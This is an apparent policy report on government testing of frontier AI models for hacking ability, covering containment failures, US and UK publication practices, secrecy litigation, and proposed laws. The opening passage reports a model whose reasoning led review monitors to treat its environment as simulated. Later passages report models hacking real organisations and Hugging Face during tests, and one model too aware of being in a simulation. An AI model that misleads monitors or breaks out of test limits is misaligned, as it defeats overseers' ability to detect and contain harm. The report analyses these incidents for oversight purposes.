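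Real-time monitoring has a similar weakness if it relies on what a model writes. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing completed runs would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in that model's own incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Evaluators therefore need to monitor an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

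In August the institute said it planned to have METR do an independent review, but the two had not agreed on its scope. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues published their investigation, the institute was giving METR the transcripts and other access. METR had apparently published no findings on the British incident by early December.

For now, the most detailed accounts come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model. They worked closely together on their investigations. Both have been fairly candid, but both have a stake in the findings. An outside reviewer could be especially useful on management questions, such as why nobody revisited the decision about internet access. METR has a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

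### The October guidance

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had hacked real organisations or websites during testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases most like the British one, testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

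In October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say it may also be useful to companies that deploy such agents.

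They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's policies or security measures, whether "explicit or implicit". The British incident would almost certainly qualify, even though the institute had not spelled out every limit, because the definition also covers implicit ones.

Several of the recommendations correspond closely to what went wrong in July.

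| Problem in the British test | Recommendation in the American guidance |
|---|---|
| Open internet access | Allow only approved connections where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| No explicit limits in the instructions | State the scope of the task and any restrictions |
| Agents used what earlier ones had left | Use infrastructure once where possible, and limit communication between agents |
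| Monitoring not built for the evaluation | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work |

The agencies also want evaluators to be able to stop an agent quickly, rehearse their response to an incident and preserve the evidence. After an incident, an organisation should strengthen its containment before restarting the agents, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson highlights the advice that senior executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that companies work with independent auditors.

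Johnson reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, including METR, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is so much data to examine. The guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone.

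This advice is voluntary, although two senators called that same week for mandatory standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). The NSA and CISA also help run the classified benchmark, and it isn't public whether their own tests meet the standard they recommend to industry.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, published narrower guidance on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* focuses on higher-risk tests, including those in which evaluators have reduced a model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards and advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

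### Realism and containment

The British institute allowed internet access to make its test realistic. Irregular, which ran the tests behind some of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the models internet access unintentionally. In a post-mortem, it also argued for realism, saying that a full test of the models' cyber abilities requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

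There was some confusion between Irregular and its clients about how realistic the tests were supposed to be. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they expected different things from tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). This is a problem for governments too, since a developer, an agency and a contractor may all take part in the same evaluation.

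The argument for containment is that testers can't know in advance how a new model will behave, which is partly why they test it. In a post about its investigation, AISI (2026) accepted that an environment must prevent harm whether or not a model acts as expected. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also thinks its models should behave properly when other protections fail.

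The institute's compromise is to control internet access in detail and require staff to justify it each time. This could preserve much of the realism, because the agents mainly needed the internet to download tools. Some risk will remain, because a site that supplies tools may also let an agent post messages or contact people. Scores from the restricted tests may also be slightly lower than earlier ones, so comparisons over time will need care.

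Containment can make a measurement better as well as worse. It prevents some cheating and gives the agent fewer mixed signals about what is real. When a simulated company is connected to the real internet, the agent sees evidence both that its surroundings are real and that they are simulated. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested a model on such an exercise before the incidents.

But a closed simulation may be easier for a model to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it showed too much awareness of being in one. Such awareness is a serious problem for studying how a model would behave unsupervised, but it matters less for measuring hacking ability, because a model that recognises a simulation still has to find its way through the network. So for most government cyber tests, the case for strict containment is stronger than the general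 argument for realism suggests.

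## Who sees the results and what follows from them

British officials often publish a summary of a government hacking test, with figures and caveats. American officials share results mainly with the developer and with each other. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews, and it has since refused to release the August framework. A bad result could delay a model or limit who gets it, but there is no public case of a government test result changing a developer's release plans.

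### Developers and other agencies

The developer is usually the first outsider to learn a result. CAISI's duties include giving companies feedback on the models it assesses. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has not written those duties into law, so the administration could drop them at any time.

Executive Order 14409 lets agencies decide whether to share their classified assessments with developers. The June letter from Senator Budd's office treats this as the NSA director's decision, though the order's wording is ambiguous. A company could therefore learn that its model is covered, and expect a review, without learning which attacks the model managed or what to fix.

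CAISI probably shares its results more freely inside the government. According to Gizmodo, it would still evaluate models and work with other agencies after the June instruction, and the TRAINS taskforce gives it an easy way to reach them.

### Published results in Britain

UK AISI's reports on individual models typically give the number of attempts, the token budget and how the test was easier than a real attack. They don't include the solutions.

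UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and updated it on 12 August. They describe the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks, and their charts include margins of error. Readers can learn roughly how dangerous Kimi K3 is, but not how to carry out an attack.

Britain's institute publishes results, but no act of Parliament appears to require it to, so ministers could presumably tell it to stop.

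### The reported halt at CAISI

On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons.

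The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The instruction isn't public, and accounts of its scope differ slightly. Gizmodo describes a pause on reports of model reviews in general, while *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order to stop reporting on the capabilities of "leading" models.

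CAISI published evaluations of at least two models after the instruction, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both of which are Chinese open-weight models. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. The pause is less likely to have ended, because CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, before the White House had finished the framework.

There would be a political reason for such an exception. Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. But if CAISI publishes only evaluations of Chinese models, the public will learn about American models mainly through comparisons with Chinese ones.

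In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This may well be true of test results, but it is too broad if "research" includes guidance, because NIST was seeking comments on one of the centre's drafts that month.

The halt probably changed less than it seems to have, because CAISI had apparently published only a small share of its evaluations before June.

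### The unpublished framework

The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework for reviewing models, though Axios noted that it doesn't require the White House to publish the framework.

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is hardly a reason. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) relayed two better reasons, national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The second has become weaker with time, since the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and by the end of October the White House was fighting in court to keep it unpublished.

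On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis, along with the equivalent records for the clearinghouse for software flaws. It says it isn't seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to release the records by 30 September. It argued that new models were already going through the review, so a slow victory would be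 of little use.

After the science office's heavily redacted release in September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld every record it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). But the law requires an agency to justify what it withholds, and the office's index of the records is surprisingly informative.

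| Withheld records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberations |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

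The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be classified. But the office says it can't separate out any part for release, even though it went through the document with several companies in August. A judge could ask the government to explain this. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

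The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and the clearinghouse. This suggests the framework has no separate legal basis, though it may not need much of one if companies really are free to refuse. The index lists no terms of participation for the clearinghouse.

### The choice of trusted partners

A covered model's score doesn't determine which trusted partners get it early, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

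The index gives the best public evidence of how partners are chosen. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So developers apparently suggest some of their own customers, and officials tell them which are cleared. The messages began more than a month before the White House finished the framework and continued for more than a month afterwards, so officials were still clearing partners in mid-September.

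If partners have to come from a customer list, organisations that don't already buy from a leading AI company may have little chance of being chosen. That could exclude the rural hospitals and community banks that the order mentions. Protect Democracy makes a similar complaint about independent and open-source programmers, who write software that many companies depend on but seem to have no way to become partners. AI companies could partly solve this by nominating such groups themselves, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software.

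The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. For example, a power company might qualify because it runs part of the grid and can store the model securely. Unsuccessful applicants would then know what to improve, and officials would find it harder to reward political allies. NIST could publish the criteria without naming the partners.

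### Software flaws and the clearinghouse

Officials can use a test score to judge how capable a model is. If the model also finds an unknown flaw in real software, somebody can then repair the flaw. Most published government tests produce only scores, because they use simulated networks or flaws that are already known.

Suppose testers let a new model examine a program that many hospitals use, and it finds a way to read patients' records. The program's maker needs to confirm the flaw and write a patch, and the hospitals then need to install it, ideally before the public can use the model. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate this work, including distributing patches, according to a House Republican summary of the order. The government hasn't made public whether its testers must tell the clearinghouse about the flaws they find.

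The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It said the programme had already begun to receive and rank flaws from several industries, but it didn't name the participating companies or publish their terms, according to Protect Democracy.

GOLD EAGLE also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might well advise it to keep quiet about a flaw. The law lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. A senior official said in July that without another extension, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

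When Protect Democracy sued, it expected the House to pass a Senate bill extending the protections only until 11 December. The House had also included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had no such extension, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, was holding out for other changes. Companies may therefore be reluctant to make long-term arrangements that depend on the clearinghouse.

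### Effects on releases

A developer that receives a worrying result could delay the model's release, retrain it, add filters or limit it to selected customers. Officials can't require any of this under the June order, but they have other ways to apply pressure.

The clearest example is the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, which led to a worldwide suspension of access to both models. The department relied on an export-control power that, according to Protect Democracy, it had never used to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited group of trusted partners, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

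The government altered a release in this case, but there is no public evidence that it did so because of its own test. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials were therefore hearing about risks from companies as well as from testers, though the article doesn't establish that Amazon's concerns led to the directive.

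OpenAI's case is similar. In late June it agreed to a government request to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners, according to news reports cited by Protect Democracy. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Nobody has published a test result that explains the request or the decision to end the restriction.

The messages in the October index may be indirect evidence that test results matter. They concern early access to "a covered model", and a model is supposed to become covered because of its score on the classified benchmark. If this model did, a test result helped determine who got it first. But the index doesn't name the model or the developer, and the first messages predate the framework.

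UK AISI supported OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the closest public link between a government test and a developer's decision, but it doesn't show that the test changed the model's release.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that test results have no effect, because a company that fixed a problem after a government test would have little reason to announce it and might not be allowed to. But the public can't credit the programme with improvements that companies don't disclose.

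### The arguments for secrecy and publication

Some results should stay secret, at least for a time. A detailed report might show attackers which techniques work with a particular model. Publishing a score for an unreleased model would give competitors information about a company's plans, and companies might then stop volunteering their models. Naming the trusted partners would reveal a developer's customers and show thieves which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool.

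These arguments are much weaker for the programme's rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Since the largest developers already know the rules, secrecy mostly keeps them from smaller competitors, outside researchers and members of Congress.

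Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see who helped shape the framework. Budd, from the other side of politics, made the related argument that open findings help other researchers improve their own tests.

Publication would also make it easier to check whether officials treat companies equally. This is a particular concern because the Trump administration has fought publicly with Anthropic, one of the main developers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. If Anthropic's next model spent 30 days in review and a rival's spent five, there might be a good technical reason, but outsiders could not tell without publication.

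Defenders have the most practical reason to see the results. A company that isn't a trusted partner gets no early access, so a public warning may be its only notice that attacks are about to become easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre based its public warning on the Zero Energy results, which it could hardly have done if they had been secret.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy compares the government's secrecy with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. By late August, both OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy argues that other evaluators can't tell whether the government checks for the same kind of failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because describing a past incident carries less risk than describing a live test of an unreleased model. But it shows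 that companies can explain a serious security failure in detail.

The best compromise is to withhold the tasks but publish the methods and a summary for each model, much as UK AISI does. The agencies could wait until the model's public release, when there is less commercial information to protect, and withhold any flaw until the maker of the affected product has patched it. They could also publish the criteria for trusted partners and the number of partners in each industry. CAISI has experience with this approach because it helped write the Kimi K3 assessment.

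A summary still wouldn't let outsiders repeat the test, so they would have to trust the agency's figures to some extent. Officials could also publish only the results that suited them, such as poor scores for Chinese models. Requiring a summary for every released model the government had reviewed would prevent much of that. The NSA would probably object that even a short summary reveals something about its benchmark. CAISI could then publish results from its own unclassified tests of the same models, roughly as it did before June.

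## Whether testing should stay voluntary

Developers can refuse a government hacking test in the United States and Britain. No refusal has become public, though the American programme is too secretive for outsiders to know whether any developer has refused. The European Union has binding rules for the same companies. Several members of Congress want binding rules too, but Congress had not passed any of their proposals by early December 2026. Two of the best-known American proposals would not require a government hacking test.

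### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of the current American approach mostly want to avoid licensing. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the June order for rejecting licensing and keeping the government's dealings with developers voluntary (ICLE, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). According to the Hoover Institution, the administration wants to see what frontier models can do without slowing American developers and giving China an advantage.

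Voluntary testing can also start sooner. The agencies finished a voluntary framework in 60 days. As an article in Just Security points out, a mandatory scheme would have needed authority from a statute.

The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is probably that it encourages developers to cooperate. Besides access to a model, testers need the developer to switch off its classifiers, explain which settings work best and say when a newer version is coming. A company that resented a legal order could obey it and still be unhelpful. But a legal duty doesn't rule out cooperation. Banks talk to their supervisors constantly, even though the supervisors can compel them to answer.

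Another objection to mandatory testing is that the tests aren't ready. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that the evaluations required under a federal blueprint OpenAI published in June would rest on methods that don't yet exist. This is less of a problem for hacking than for most other risks, because flags and cyber ranges give fairly clear results. But it is still a problem for any law that names a particular test, since models solved Zero Energy the first time the British institute used it.

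Stout likes the order but warned that the review could become a form of gatekeeping that favours established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage. Another Just Security article welcomes the same possibility, arguing that the order disclaims licensing but creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

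### Pressure without a penalty

The order sets no penalty for refusing, but a company that refuses may be at a disadvantage in government contracts, early access to federal resources and the choice of trusted partners. The events of June and July 2026 suggest that companies can face much stronger pressure.

On 26 June, two weeks after export controls took two Anthropic models off the market, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which came the next day.

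The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, on the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion. He told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

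Thierer objects to the burden on companies. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Until Congress does so, it fears favouritism, such as an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

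"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because a company held back a product until officials were satisfied. The word fits the framework itself less well, because no public case since the White House finished it in August shows officials using it to stop a release. A formal licence would also come with published criteria and usually a right of appeal, so companies now have less protection than they would under a licensing law, though they may also have fewer obligations.

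OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about 13 days, which is the clearest documented delay. However, there is no evidence that OpenAI delayed or refused a test.

Members of Congress have complained about the uncertainty too. In August, senators asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" and for the standards officials use to limit access to a model, and they wanted an answer within 30 days (Sen. Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about the secret framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

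According to CyberScoop, senators also warned that sudden, unexplained restrictions could make American models look unreliable. They noted that a Chinese AI company's share price nearly doubled while the controls on Anthropic were in force. The price may have risen for other reasons, but a foreign hospital or bank would have good reason to hesitate before relying on a product that could become unavailable with ninety minutes' notice.

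### The case for compulsion

On 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose signatories are as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and closer examination of models both before companies use them internally and before release.

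The basic worry about voluntary testing is that the company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse. This is a serious weakness, but officials would probably notice if a leading developer stopped submitting models, and they could still test the model once it was on sale. They would lose the time to warn defenders, though, which is the main reason for testing before release.

Anthropic has asked for binding rules too. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also wanted mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This would apply only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, so most small competitors would avoid the cost.

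Mandatory testing can be separated from licensing, though people arguing about them often treat them as the same thing. A law could require developers to hand over their most capable models for a month of testing without giving officials any say over release. Because companies could not refuse, the government would get reliable warning of dangerous hacking abilities. Thierer's objection would apply to such a law only if officials used other powers to punish a bad result, as they could now.

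### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a single national standard focused on the largest developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's interim rule, and a company's duties grow with its size.

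| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor each year; report regularly on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed private organisation to assess its handling of catastrophic risk, with reports at least every six months |

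The licensed organisations would judge a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk. Their assessments could include hacking tests, and they would have to tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks they planned to use. But a developer could obey the entire act and still refuse to give a model to CAISI or the NSA for government testing.

The government's main new power would be an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and violations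 could cost $10 million a day.

A government test could provide the evidence for an order, but secrecy would make that evidence hard to use. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have to show the developer all the information behind the order. Officials who relied on the classified benchmark would then have to reveal results, and perhaps methods, that the NSA prefers to keep secret.

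The act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This addresses the complaint about licensing by other means. If the act had been law in June, Anthropic could have asked a court to set aside the export controls. But the Commerce Department might have replied that it acted for another reason, such as a security concern short of catastrophe, so the clause would reduce this kind of pressure but not end it.

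Another weakness is that the department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

The act would also be slow to take effect. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until about 30 June to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first private assessor the next day, a very large developer would have until July 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Models have improved a great deal in less time. The ban on state laws covering the same subjects has no such delay. Capitol Releases quoted one safety advocate who wanted state laws to survive until their federal replacements were ready, and another who called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

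The bill has also moved slowly. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models under test. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it that month as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills or related measures had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

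### Proposals in the Senate

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something much closer to a compulsory government test. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Any developer above a computing threshold would have to submit its models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

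Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own AI safety framework on 7 October. NIST would set standards, and the government and outside groups would carry out "continuous" testing of the models covered. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the standards would have to address open-source models. The framework came without legislative text, and an aide said the penalties had yet to be worked out. Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position has hardened.

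Six days later she and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, and to the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says the senators want the renamed CAISI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also want it and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified private testers. These requests would improve the government's testing without obliging developers to submit anything, which may be why a Republican could sign the letter.

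Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on another bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, but didn't mention hacking. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers might then submit test results as proof, even if the law didn't require any particular test.

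### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

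The government could then block the model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act, but that act lets the department suspend a model first and defend its decision later. Persuading a judge first, as the draft requires, could take too long if a model were already helping someone attack hospitals.

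In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This seems right, given how quickly the export controls took effect in June. Anthropic was the target of those controls, so it has an interest in a law that puts a judge between officials and its products. Its case for involving a judge is also reasonable, since officials never published the evidence behind the controls.

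Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after the criticism, although the wording it agreed to rewrite was the part that overrides state laws. The draft is a company's proposal with no formal status in Congress.

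### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. A single violation would have to continue for about three years to cost as much under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day.

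There is no public sign that the Commission has used these powers to measure a model's hacking ability. Its known inquiries concern whether companies test their models safely. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month.

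The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this covers the tests that went wrong, but the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. A company could say that it was running a simulation and the agents reached the internet by accident, and the Commission could reply that the agents hacked real organisations. How the exclusion is interpreted will also matter for future tests, because a broad exemption would leave the Commission with little power over a model until its developer released it.

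The European act doesn't require governments to test AI models before release, so it is a poor template for a law that would. Europe's experience also suggests that a testing programme needs more than legal power. Britain's institute has published detailed results on many models without being able to compel anyone, while the Commission has strong powers but hasn't published any hacking results. Four months is too short to judge the Commission, but a new American law could easily create powers that produce no results if Congress didn't also pay for testers.

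### Participation, internal models and open weights

A voluntary programme can work well if the few companies with the most capable models all take part. CAISI's agreements cover five developers, including the three usually considered the leaders. But attackers need only one strong model, so a single leading developer that refuses to take part could undermine the programme. Even if developers submitted 95% of their dangerous models, one in 20 would still reach the public without a warning, and those might include the most capable model.

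The programme also depends on which versions developers submit. The 30-day period is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may never have a reason to offer it. Such a model can still do damage, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. Mandatory testing would probably add most for models kept in-house. The FRONTIER Act's assessments and emergency orders cover internal use, and large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from that use every three months unless they agreed a different schedule.

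Mandatory testing would help much less with foreign open-weight models, which neither the August framework nor CAISI's agreements with American companies cover. Congress can threaten a Chinese developer's business in America, but many open-weight developers have little business there to lose. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt companies with less than $5 billion in revenue from its outside assessments. The EU can keep a provider out of its market, but it can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

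Developers of American open-weight models are subject to US courts, and the FRONTIER Act does not exempt them. An emergency order could stop such a developer from publishing a model's weights, but only if someone had found the danger beforehand. The voluntary framework currently excludes these models, so companies cannot volunteer them for testing under it. A duty to test them before release would fill that gap.
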